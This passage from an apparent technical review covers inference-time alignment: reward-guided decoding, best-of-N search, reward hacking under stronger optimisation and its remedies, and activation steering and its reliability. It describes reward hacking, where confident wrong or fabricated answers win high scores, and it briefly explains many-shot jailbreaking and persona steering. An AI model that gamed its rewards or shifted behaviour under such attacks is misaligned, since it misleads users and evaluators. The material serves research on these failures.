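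Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, average quality on such curves either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The main condition is that searching harder must always shift the odds towards the higher-scoring of any two answers. Best-of-N meets this condition. For example, going from 4 candidates to 12 raises the odds of returning an answer at rank 0.9 rather than one at rank 0.6 from about 3 to 1 to about 86 to 1. The theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-N, which draws one of the *N* answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely, instead of always taking the top one.

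The paper calls the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which is misleading because hacking depends on how quality changes with the score. It occurs if quality rises with the score among low-scoring answers and falls with it among high-scoring ones. If the reward model ranks even the highest-scoring answers correctly, more search improves quality. As search increases, quality can also fall from the start, or fall first and then recover.

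The theorem is also too broad as stated, because it allows any bounded measure of quality. Suppose quality in the example has a second peak of the same height among the top one in ten thousand answers. The average then rises to 0.68 at 12 candidates, falls to about 0.18 at 350 and climbs back to 0.68 at 10,000, so it changes direction three times if the search continues. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with *N*. The single-peak result does hold when quality rises and then falls along the ranking, as in the table. This is probably the usual case, but a developer can't assume it.

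With real reward models, accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of candidate answers grows. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions with known solutions and used a reward model to choose among up to 512 answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On the harder reasoning problems of BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. In one case, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was a long step-by-step solution that got a simple sum about laundry wrong.

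### Two failures that look alike

Steering harder can also make the text degenerate, which researchers call over-steering. The measured reward falls when this happens but keeps rising during reward hacking, so a developer who watches only the reward will notice over-steering and miss reward hacking.

The causes differ too. If the software followed the reweighting formula exactly, a higher steering strength could never lower the average reward, because the average rises at a rate equal to the reward's variance, which is never negative. If the average reward falls, the software is following the formula inaccurately, usually because its scores for unfinished text are wrong. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) gives an example in which a draft that stops in the middle of a word can score below a worse draft that stops in a better place. Reward hacking would happen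 even if the scores for unfinished text were perfect, because the error is in the reward itself.

Wang, Lin and colleagues showed reward hacking with ARGS (alignment as reward-guided search). This token-by-token method applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text and always picks the token with the best combination of probability and score. They used it to guide Qwen3 8B on 1,000 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, at strengths of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. GPT-4 compared 300 of the guided answers with unguided ones.

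At strength 0.5, they saw no reward hacking. At higher strengths the average reward went up, but the "win-tie rate", the share of guided answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unguided ones, dropped below 40%. Two equally good methods would score at least 50%, because ties count in favour of guidance. GPT-4 therefore preferred the unguided answer more than 60% of the time.

Moderate guidance still helped. For their main tests, the researchers chose the strength that worked best before either failure began, and ARGS raised the average reward on the same kind of prompts from 2.76 to 3.23. GPT-4 is also an imperfect judge, but the search did not optimise for its judgements, so its errors are less likely to be the ones the search exploited.

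### Capping the reward

The simplest remedy is to cap scores at some limit. This assumes that very high scores are untrustworthy and that the differences between them don't matter much. The cap also limits how far steering can go. If all scores lie between 0 and 2, guidance at strength 2 can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most e⁴, or about 55. With a cap of 5, the factor could reach about 22,000.

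Wang, Lin and colleagues tried both caps in the Qwen3 experiment. Both lowered the measured reward but gave higher win-tie rates than uncapped guidance at the larger strengths. With the cap of 2, hacking did not appear even at those strengths.

The drawback of capping is that excellent and merely acceptable answers get the same score. On a second dataset, of Reddit-style questions, guidance with a trained value function had raised the average reward from 2.95 to 3.10, but capping reduced it to 2.96. The cap didn't lower the average reward for ARGS, which was 3.29 with the cap and 3.26 without it.

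The researchers' own method makes better use of the range under the cap. It sets a threshold for each prompt. Answers well above it get nearly the full reward, and answers well below it get almost none. Like Alignment-Aware Decoding, the method is meant to overcome the original model's habits. Suppose the original model gives a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%, and the user's rewards for them are 1 and 2. Steering at strength 1 raises the neutral answer's share only to 23%. Exaggerating the rewards to 0 and 3 raises it to 69%.

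With this method, average rewards on the Reddit-style questions rose to 3.40 for ARGS and 3.37 for the value function. Across all the tests, GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as those of the plain methods 67% of the time. That figure includes ties, which makes the advantage look larger than it is.

### Choosing how hard to search

A developer who knows where quality peaks can stop optimizing there. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging, and their algorithm HedgeTune finds the peak from a sample of answers that have both a reward-model score and a true score. The true scores might come from people, or from a judge model that is too expensive to use on every answer.

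HedgeTune first converts the reward-model scores to ranks from 0 to 1. In best-of-N, adding a candidate makes answers ranked above e^(−1/*N*) more likely to be chosen and those below it less likely. With 12 candidates, this threshold is about 0.92. HedgeTune looks for the *N* at which the quality gained from answers above the threshold equals the quality lost from those below it. If quality peaks at more than one *N*, HedgeTune could find a peak that isn't the highest.

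To test hedging, the researchers had a small model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the reward for the top-scoring summaries. When they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen strength gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, starting at around 50 candidates. They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores they used as the measure of true quality. Hacking was worse when the training data were scarce or had wrong labels. Soft best-of-N reached the same peak as best-of-N and then stayed nearly level as the number of candidates grew. In some runs, using the small reward model was harmful from the start, so it was best not to use it.

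Hedging therefore finds the best point on an existing curve but can't raise the curve. It also assumes the calibration sample resembles the prompts users will send later.

Best-of-Poisson, from the same paper, lets the developer adjust the average number of candidates continuously instead of in whole steps. The software draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many answers and returns the one with the highest score. The chance that every answer falls below rank *x* is *x* × e^(−μ(1−*x*)). Apart from the factor *x*, this is an exponential curve, much like the one the reweighting formula requires.

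For the same average rank, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 above the theoretical minimum. This bound applies to ranks rather than raw scores, so the method matches the formula only if the raw scores are evenly spread. Best-of-Poisson doesn't prevent reward hacking either. The true quality of its outputs rises and falls much as it does with best-of-N, and HedgeTune still has to choose μ.

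A small set of true scores can also help combine several reward models. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends HedgeTune to do this, and allows negative weights for scorers that tend to be wrong. Its analysis of questions with two possible answers shows why the scorers should differ. Under its assumptions, four scorers that are each right 84% of the time are right 98% of the time together if their errors are independent, but only 90% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more similar scorers can't raise accuracy above 92%.

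### Staying with plausible text

Another approach is to restrict the choice to tokens that are plausible under the original model. Alignment-Aware Decoding needs such a rule to avoid gibberish. But ARGS still showed reward hacking, even though it considers only the most likely tokens (ten in the main experiments). Such a rule can let through an overlong, confident and wrong answer, because each token in it can be plausible.

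Restrictions on whole answers look more promising. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that ordinary best-of-N is optimal for winning pairwise comparisons if the developer picks the right *N*. They also propose a version that penalises answers the original model was unlikely to write, and prove that its performance does not get worse as *N* grows. Both results assume that the reward model rarely gives the worse of two typical answers a higher score.

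Yu and colleagues instead penalise answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's activations on ordinary answers, and treat a large error as a sign that an answer is unusual. They then subtract a multiple of this error from the answer's score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each answer was chosen from 512 candidates.

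| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty recovered all the lost accuracy and a little more. But choosing the most typical answer did nearly as well there, and it did better than the penalty on the two harder tests, where the reward model made results worse. The network had learned from answers to GSM8K problems, so part of the penalty's success may come from favouring the expected format. The laundry solution, for example, lacked the required final line and dropped from first to 996th place.

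All such penalties treat unusual answers as bad, so they may reject an unusually good one. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that the right amount of caution depends on the prompt. Picking the highest-scoring answer is a reasonable way to find an outstanding one when very high scores are rare, but if many answers score near the top, errors in the scores matter more and selection should be more cautious. Their method uses the candidates' scores to estimate which case applies and adjusts the selection rule to match. It outperformed fixed rules in tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

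### What a score can express, and what it misses

Despite its faults, a scoring function can express preferences that a fixed steering vector can't, because a score can depend on the whole answer, while the vector pushes every activation in the same direction whatever the model has written so far. For example, a score can reward feedback that names one weakness in a poem but not feedback that names six. A good value function would then stop pushing for criticism once the model has named the first weakness. A score can also reward a correct final result however the answer reaches it.

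Scores are also easy to combine. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* uses two reward models for image descriptions, one that penalises mentioning objects that aren't in the picture and one that rewards mentioning objects that are. A single weight balances them, and a user can change it for each request.

Steering by a score can't favor one text over another when both receive the same score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that this may happen with a valid proof and a fabricated one, because the scorer compresses many qualities into one number. The reweighting formula then multiplies both proofs' probabilities by the same factor. If the original model is three times as likely to write the fabricated proof as the valid one, the steered model will be too, at any steering strength.

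## How does changing a model's activations change its behaviour?

Activation steering changes the internal values from which a model computes the odds of each possible text, whereas a scoring function adjusts the odds between texts that the model might write anyway. Steering needs no reward model and adds almost no time per token, but the developer has to find a direction in the activations that changes the model's behaviour as intended.

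### The basic recipe

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), a popular version of this difference-of-means method, has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in the target behaviour, such as an honest and a flattering answer to the same request.
2. Run each text through the model and record the activation at one layer, usually at the last token.
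3. Average the honest activations, average the flattering ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector.
4. While the model writes a new answer, add a multiple of this vector to each token's activation at that layer.

As a formula, this is

*steered activation = activation + strength × (honest mean − flattering mean)*

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Call them *x* and *y*, and take three pairs of answers:

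| Pair | Flattering answer | Honest answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 4) | (2, 0) | (−3, −4) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (0, 6) | (−3, 6) |
| Mean | (4, 2) | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) |

The steering vector is (−3, 1). Suppose the model is about to finish the sentence "Your poem is", its activation is (4, 1), and the only possible continuations are "wonderful" and "flawed". Suppose also that the remaining layers compute *x* − *y* and use the result as the gap between the two words' raw scores.

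| Strength | Steered activation | Score gap | Probability of "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1) | 3 | 95% |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 1.5) | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | (1, 2) | −1 | 27% |
| 1.5 | (−0.5, 2.5) | −3 | 5% |

Each step lowers the score gap by 2. The probability falls by 22 percentage points, then 46, then 22, so steering has the most effect when the probability is near 50%. In a real model, the later layers do far more than one subtraction, and the effect is less regular.

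Of all single vectors, the mean difference brings the flattering activations closest to their honest partners, measured by average squared distance. But adding it can do harm when the model is already behaving well. At strength 1, it moves the honest activation (1, 3) to (−2, 4), where *x* is lower than in any of the examples. According to Wehner and colleagues, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) showed both the advantage and the problem.

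### Texts, layer, position and strength

Pairs are useful because both answers share a topic, which cancels in the subtraction. If the honest answers were mostly about poems and the flattering ones mostly about business plans, the vector would also push the model towards poetry.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how much a skewed training set can harm a steering vector. They built vectors for ten concepts from two training sets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. Their baseline vector was the concept's mean activation minus the average of the means for all the groups of texts. With the skewed data, its overall score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction (1 means the same direction,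 0 a right angle), so it was mostly a topic vector. When the researchers removed the topic component, using labels they would not normally have, the score rose to 0.583. Their method, which keeps the directions in which the target concept's activations vary and discards those in which the other concepts' activations also vary, reached 0.543 without topic labels.

Formatting details can also distort a vector. In many datasets the model chooses between answers labelled A and B, and researchers record the activation at the letter. Wehner and colleagues warn that the answers must be assigned to the letters at random, because otherwise the vector may encode the letter.

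Developers often compute a vector at every layer and keep the one that works best in tests. Xenos and colleagues used layer 15 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 in Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. These layers are all close to the middle of the model, as were those in Kelkar and colleagues' flattery experiment. A plausible reason is that the early layers don't yet represent what the text is about, while a change near the end leaves few layers to process it. Layer numbers don't transfer well between models. Layer 20, which Yang and colleagues used in two sizes of Gemma 2, is about halfway through the larger model but three quarters of the way through the smaller one.

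Some researchers record activations at the last token, and others average them over the whole text. They also have to decide which tokens to steer. Most steer all of them, but *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers each token with probability *p*. A lower *p* weakens the effect but makes the text more fluent.

A steering strength of 2 can be a large or small change, because vectors and activations differ in length. Xenos and colleagues therefore scale each vector to length 1, then multiply it by a fraction of the length of the activation they are steering. If the activation has length 100 and the fraction is 0.1, the added vector has length 10. Adding too large a vector produces activations unlike any the later layers processed in training, and the text becomes incoherent. Spherical Steering partly prevents this by rotating the activation towards the target direction, which leaves its length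 unchanged.

### Other ways to find a direction

An average includes every accidental difference between the two groups of texts, so researchers often apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences between pairs, to keep the main pattern and drop the rest. PCA finds the line along which a set of points varies most, but as Im and Li point out, this can be an entirely different direction from the shift between the two groups. In the table of flattering and honest answers, all three differences have the same *x* and very different values of *y*. Standard PCA subtracts the mean first, so it would return the *y* axis and miss the change in *x*, which is the only consistent difference between the answers.

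A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, deals with this by learning the boundary between the groups. Its learned weights serve as the steering vector. In the example, it could separate the answers perfectly by classifying any activation with *x* above 2.5 as flattering, so its direction would be (−1, 0). Probes ignore variation that doesn't help to tell the groups apart. But they give a direction without a distance, so the probe wouldn't show that the honest answers lie 3 units away.

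PCA, probes and mean differences all derive a direction from existing texts. The direction can separate those texts very well and still have little influence on what the model writes next. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with AxBench, instead freezes the model's weights and uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when added to the activations, makes a set of example answers more probable. The example answers are written by a model prompted to include the concept. ReFT-r1 also trains the same direction to detect the concept in text, so it can be used as a probe.

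Training on example answers still rewards everything those answers have in common, including their format and length. RePS addresses this by training on preferences between answers with and without the concept, raising the probability of one relative to the other. Making both answers more probable by the same factor brings no benefit, so the vector is less likely to pick up features they share.

### Pushing some tokens harder than others

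All these methods usually end by adding the same vector, at the same strength, to every token's activations, whereas a prompt affects some tokens more than others. To measure this, Heyman and Vandeputte took answers that Llama 3.2 3B had written under a prompt asking for sycophancy and ran each one through the model with and without that prompt. The difference between the two sets of activations is the prompt's effect on each token. This effect was uneven across tokens, as it was for other targets and models.

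Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), copies the pattern with a gate:

*push on a token = strength × max(0, w · activation + b) × steering vector*

Training sets the weights *w*, the number *b* and the steering vector. In the two-number example, let *w* be (1, 0) and *b* be −2. A token with activation (4, 1) then has a gate value of 4 − 2 = 2 and gets a strong push. For a token with activation (1.5, 3), 1.5 − 2 is negative, so the gate value is zero and the token gets no push.

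To train PSR, Heyman and Vandeputte had the model write answers under the steering prompt and could discard those that a judge model found incoherent or off target. They then adjusted the gate and vector until the activations without the prompt resembled those with it. With filtering, PSR learns only from answers where the prompt worked, so it could in principle do better than the prompt. The single-layer version is limited because a prompt also acts in later layers. Another version trains a gate and a vector in every layer together, so that each layer can account for changes made in earlier ones.

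PSR still needs new data and training for every target. HyperSteer avoids this by training a second network on many written descriptions of targets. The network takes a description and the model's activations and produces a steering vector, and it can do this for new descriptions without further training. A related method, FLAS, produces a direction for each point in activation space instead of a single vector, so an activation can follow a curved path to the target.

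### The linear representation hypothesis

It is surprising that adding a fixed list of numbers to a huge nonlinear network makes it more honest. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a trained model represents high-level concepts as directions in activation space. An activation is then approximately a sum:

*activation = (amount of concept 1) × direction 1 + (amount of concept 2) × direction 2 + …*

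A language model may represent concepts as directions in its activations, with the amount of each direction reflecting how strongly that concept is present. This idea goes back to work on word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". If this holds for language models, steering works by changing the amount of one concept.

John Hewitt of Columbia University tests two parts of the hypothesis, as Chris Olah of Anthropic formulated it. *Intensity as scaling* means a longer vector represents more of the same concept, or more confidence that the concept is present. *Composition as addition* means the model represents two concepts together as the sum of their vectors, so adding an honesty vector to an informality vector should produce informal honesty.

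*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to two assumptions: that scaling a steering vector changes only the strength of its effect, and that adding two vectors combines their effects. For scaling, Hewitt used gradient descent to learn one direction and four strengths. At each strength, the vector steered a language model towards a different one of four tasks, and only that task. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. For addition, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steered towards their own task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

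These results are less mysterious if one considers what the later layers can compute. Let *s* be the strength of a push. A layer with three simple units can compute

*max(0, s − 1) − 2 × max(0, s − 2) + max(0, s − 3)*

This is 1 when *s* is 2, and 0 when *s* is at most 1 or at least 3. A model could therefore contain a behaviour that switches on near strength 2 and off again by strength 3, and a different behaviour could appear at strength 5. It is unclear whether Hewitt's vectors work through a mechanism this simple, but the architecture allows it.

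One objection is that these trained vectors are unnatural. Gradient descent searched an enormous space for directions with strange properties, and finding some doesn't show that the model itself uses them. Hewitt replies that an average of activations is also an odd object, that trained vectors steer better than averages, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely.

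The objection has some force, because the hypothesis is about how a model represents concepts, while Hewitt's experiments show the effects of adding a specially trained vector. They don't show that an ordinary difference-of-means vector for honesty would steer toward something else at twice the strength. But they do refute the claim that scaling and addition hold for every direction that steers well. They also show that a common inference is unsound: we can't conclude that a vector is how the model represents negativity just because adding it makes the model more negative.

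That inference was already doubtful. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that many different vectors can have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. The same is true in the poem example, where the later layers depend only on *x* − *y*, so adding (−3, 1), (−4, 0) or (0, 4) changes the output by the same amount.

Linear probes and steering vectors still work often enough to be useful, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear. The evidence doesn't rule out a weaker hypothesis, that models represent *some* concepts as directions over some range of strengths. Developers therefore can't rely on a test at strength 1 to establish what will happen at strength 3, and they need to test two vectors together even if each is safe separately.

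### Steering as a change of belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) instead explains steering by its effect on the model's output. It describes both steering and putting examples in the prompt as ways of changing the model's belief in a concept, meaning the probability the model gives to that concept over the alternative.

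In Bayesian reasoning, a belief combines a prior, held before any evidence, with the evidence itself. Bigelow and colleagues treat examples in the prompt as evidence and steering as a change to the prior. Because prior and evidence add up when one takes logarithms of the odds, their model is short:

*log-odds of the concept = b + a × strength + g × Nᵏ*

Here *b* is the starting belief, *a* is the effect of one unit of steering, *N* is the number of examples and *g* is the weight of the evidence. The exponent *k* is below 1, so each example adds less than the one before.

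With invented values of −6 for *b*, 2 for *a*, 1 for *g* and 0.5 for *k*, the log-odds without steering reach zero (a probability of 50%) after 36 examples. The table shows how steering changes the number of examples needed to reach 50%.

| Steering strength | Examples needed to reach 50% | Probability of the behaviour after 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 64 | 2% |
| 0 | 36 | 12% |
| 1 | 16 | 50% |
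| 2 | 4 | 88% |

The model predicts that the probability of the behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as either the steering strength or *Nᵏ* increases. It also predicts that the two effects add in the log-odds, so a little steering can greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

To test this, the researchers used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions that ask whether the model would make a certain statement. Each set describes a persona that models normally reject: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, and someone who believes that life has no meaning. They built steering vectors with CAA, then varied the steering strength and the number of in-character example answers they gave Llama 3.1 8B, up to 128. Across the five personas, the formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.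 Its predicted tipping points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones.

The result matters for safety because of many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the prompt with examples of forbidden behaviour. The formula implies that a model can look safe at one prompt length but change its behaviour abruptly when the prompt is slightly longer, and that steering can change the length at which this happens.

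The evidence for *beliefs* is weaker than the correlations make it seem. The formula has four adjustable numbers and fits averages over many prompts, which are much smoother than single answers. An S-shaped curve also appears in the poem example, where a score gap changes in equal steps and no beliefs are involved. The additive effect of examples and steering is more specific evidence, but it would also appear if both simply moved the activations along the same direction.

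This account also does not really replace the linear representation hypothesis, since Bigelow and colleagues assume it when they derive the steering term. Hewitt's four-task vector is a problem for both the account and the hypothesis. It steers towards negative sentiment at one strength and towards something else at a different strength, so no single value of *a* describes its effect on sentiment.

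The two sets of results are compatible if the formula holds only over a limited range. Bigelow and colleagues found the S-shaped pattern between strengths of −3 and 3 for the three darkest personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. The pattern broke down at much larger strengths. Steering worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in another small model, Phi-4-mini. The formula also implies the same shift in log-odds for every input, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports that the size of the effect varies from one input to the next.

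Within its range, though, the formula lets a developer estimate when a model's behaviour will change sharply, which the linear representation hypothesis alone does not. The developer only needs to measure the behaviour at a few combinations of steering strength and prompt length.

### When editing weights amounts to steering

Activation steering doesn't change the model's weights, but some changes to the weights have exactly the same effect. Many network layers multiply their input by a matrix and then add a fixed list of numbers, called the bias. Wehner and colleagues note that adding a steering vector to such a layer's output is the same as adding it to the bias. A developer can therefore add the vector to the bias once, save the model and run it without any steering code.

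In a less obvious case that attracted a lot of attention in November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small open model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, better at mathematics without gradient-based training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers presented this as a new way to program networks, in which a language model reads and writes weights directly.

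Astra used a more familiar method. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that it wrote Python programs and could run the small model on up to 50 batches of text. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the procedure from Astra's logs. The small model tended to repeat the same few lines of reasoning until it ran out of space, which happened on 93% of the problems. Astra wrote four short pieces of productive reasoning and a looping version of each. It ran all eight texts through the model, averaged each group's activations at one layer, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a "loop direction", *u*, computed the same way as the honesty vector.

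Astra then built the push into the weights of two layers. Each of these layers ends by adding up 3,584 fixed vectors, the columns of a matrix, in amounts that depend on the current token. Some columns point partly along *u*, so the layer pushes the model towards looping whenever it uses them. Astra subtracted a multiple of that part:

*new column = column − m × (part of the column along u)*

Suppose *u* is (1, 0) and one column is (2, 3). With *m* = 1, the column becomes (0, 3) and no longer contributes to looping. With *m* = 6, it becomes (−10, 3) and contributes in the opposite direction. If the current token uses 0.5 of this column, the edit with *m* = 6 changes the layer's output by (−6, 0). If the token uses none of it, the output doesn't change. The edit adds a multiple of *u* to the activation, and the multiple depends on the current token.

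This edit is equivalent to activation steering with a strength that varies by token, as ZhiW and three colleagues (2026) explain in the post *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*. The edit pushes activations along a fixed direction, and the strength is a linear function of the current activations. PSR's gate has nearly the same form, except that it never goes below zero.

Astra found a good strength by trial and error on practice problems:

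| Edit to both layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, *m* = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, *m* = 2 | 43% |
| Every column, *m* = 3 | 48% |
| Every column, random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, *m* = 6 | 55% |

The random direction barely helped, so the gain came from the chosen direction and not from disturbing the model. The final edit changed 64 columns of 1,024 weights in each of two layers, or 131,072 weights in total.

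Treating the edit as steering also made it easier to improve. Barry replaced most of Astra's ten-hour search with a standard optimisation problem, finding the smallest set of changes that strongly affects looping tokens and barely affects productive ones. The solution changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's. Barry and ZhiW both found that Astra's short invented texts gave a better direction than real output. When Barry computed the direction from the small model's own looping output instead, the score fell to 47.8%.

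The edit almost certainly removed an obstacle to an ability the model already had, rather than teaching it any mathematics. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model already scores between 44% and 52% with its long-form "thinking" mode switched off. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

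Ordinary training can also amount to steering. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned a tiny fraction of the same Qwen model's weights, at most 139,750, on the model's own correct answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 15.4% to between 39% and 45.5%. Training had concentrated the changes on one channel in each of the first three layers, and these channels had nearly the same value for every input. Changing the weights that multiply a nearly constant value adds a nearly constant amount to the output, so the edit worked like a bias, which this model otherwise lacks. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those channels.

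Larger fine-tuning runs can also produce a steering vector. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after training on a narrow subject. The researchers recorded the activations of both versions on the first few tokens of random text and computed the difference. When they added this difference to the model's activations, it wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data, even though the random text was unrelated to the subject.

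Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive conditions under which activation steering can reproduce fine-tuning, but their result is a first-order approximation, which is reliable only for small changes. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* shows that changing weights and steering activations can give different results. Its method fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards the opposite, subtracts one set of weight changes from the other, and adds the difference to the original weights or subtracts it from them. In tests that included reducing sycophancy, the effects of this method often carried over to unfamiliar prompts better than those of activation steering before the model's general abilities began to decline.

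## How reliable are steering vectors from one input to the next?

A vector that makes a model more honest on average can still make some of its answers less honest. Tan, Chanin and colleagues drew attention to this early on in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They tested CAA vectors on two chat models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B, and found that the effect varied widely from one question to the next. On some questions the vector moved the model's answer in the wrong direction, which they called anti-steerability, and for some behaviours this happened on almost half of the questions.

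Part of the variation came from a superficial bias towards some answer labels. The vectors worked better towards A than B, for example, or "Yes" than "No", even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the training examples. This bias explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other, so the difficulty probably lies more in the behaviours, or in the questions that test for them, than in either model.

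### Predicting which vectors will fail

Braun repeated the test on Llama 2 7B Chat and looked for causes in the activations. The tests covered 36 behaviours, with 1,000 two-answer questions for each. For example, one question offers $10 now or $100 after a week, to test whether the model prefers immediate rewards. Braun built each vector from 250 questions, added it at layer 13 of 32 with a strength of 1, and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering worked on a question if it raised the target answer's raw score relative to the other answer's, and had the reverse effect if it lowered it.

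Steering vectors had the opposite of their intended effect on about a third of inputs. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable.

A reversed effect doesn't always change the answer. As in the poem example, the same shift in the gap matters most when the gap starts out small.

Two measurements of the training activations predicted which behaviours would be unreliable. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the differences that were averaged to produce it. In the earlier example of flattering and honest answers, the differences were (−3, −4), (−3, 1) and (−3, 6), and the vector was (−3, 1). The cosine similarities are 0.32, 1 and 0.71, so the agreement is 0.67. When the differences point in many directions, they partly cancel out, and the resulting vector is short and represents none of them well.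 A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

Separability measures how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the steering vector. Braun projected each activation onto the vector, then divided the distance between the two group averages by the typical spread within a group. In the flattery example, the flattering answers project to −11, −10 and −9 and the honest answers to −6, 0 and 6 (before dividing by the vector's length). The averages are 10 apart and the typical spread is 3.5, so the separability is about 2.8. When the groups overlap, the same push may move one activation across the boundary but leave another on the wrong side.

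Behaviours with high agreement or high separability had larger effects and fewer reversals. A developer can calculate both numbers before steering anything, so they are warning signs that are easy to check. The lengths of the differences were much less informative because they varied by a similar proportion for behaviours that steered well and badly. The main problem therefore seems to be the direction of the push rather than its size.

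Better training examples didn't solve the problem. Braun tried seven ways of eliciting a behaviour, using different combinations of written instructions, five worked examples and prefilled answers. The resulting vectors differed, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no method was clearly best. Between 29% and 43% of effects were reversed, depending on the method. However, all the tests used the same question format, which may have favoured vectors built from that format.

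Braun concludes that some behaviours have no single direction that represents them well, and that steering them reliably requires a more flexible method than adding a fixed vector. This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one old model.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue more optimistically in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that a useful direction often exists but takes many trials to find, because the best layer and strength differ between concepts. If they are right, researchers who use layer 13 and strength 1 for every concept would mistake a badly tuned vector for a bad one. The team tried up to 50 combinations of layer and strength per concept and had a judge model score the written answers. Directional agreement varies from layer to layer, and searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement reduced the trials needed to get within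 5% of the best result by 40% on average.

Their own results also give Braun some support. They measured how much a concept's direction rotates from one question to another, and called this its granularity. Concepts with high granularity took longer to tune (correlation 0.44) and still ended up with worse results (−0.46). Tuning helps, but it probably doesn't make all concepts equally steerable. The search also gives each setting a single overall score, so the setting with the best score could still make some answers worse.

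### One setting for every prompt

A developer who releases a steered model usually has to choose one steering strength and keep it, whatever users type. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates steering methods under this constraint. It sets one strength for each method using separate calibration questions, then checks whether the method changes the target behaviour, preserves performance on general tests such as MMLU, and still works under stress. The stress tests add role-playing instructions, reword the prompt template, translate the questions, reduce the number of examples or encode the text in Base64.

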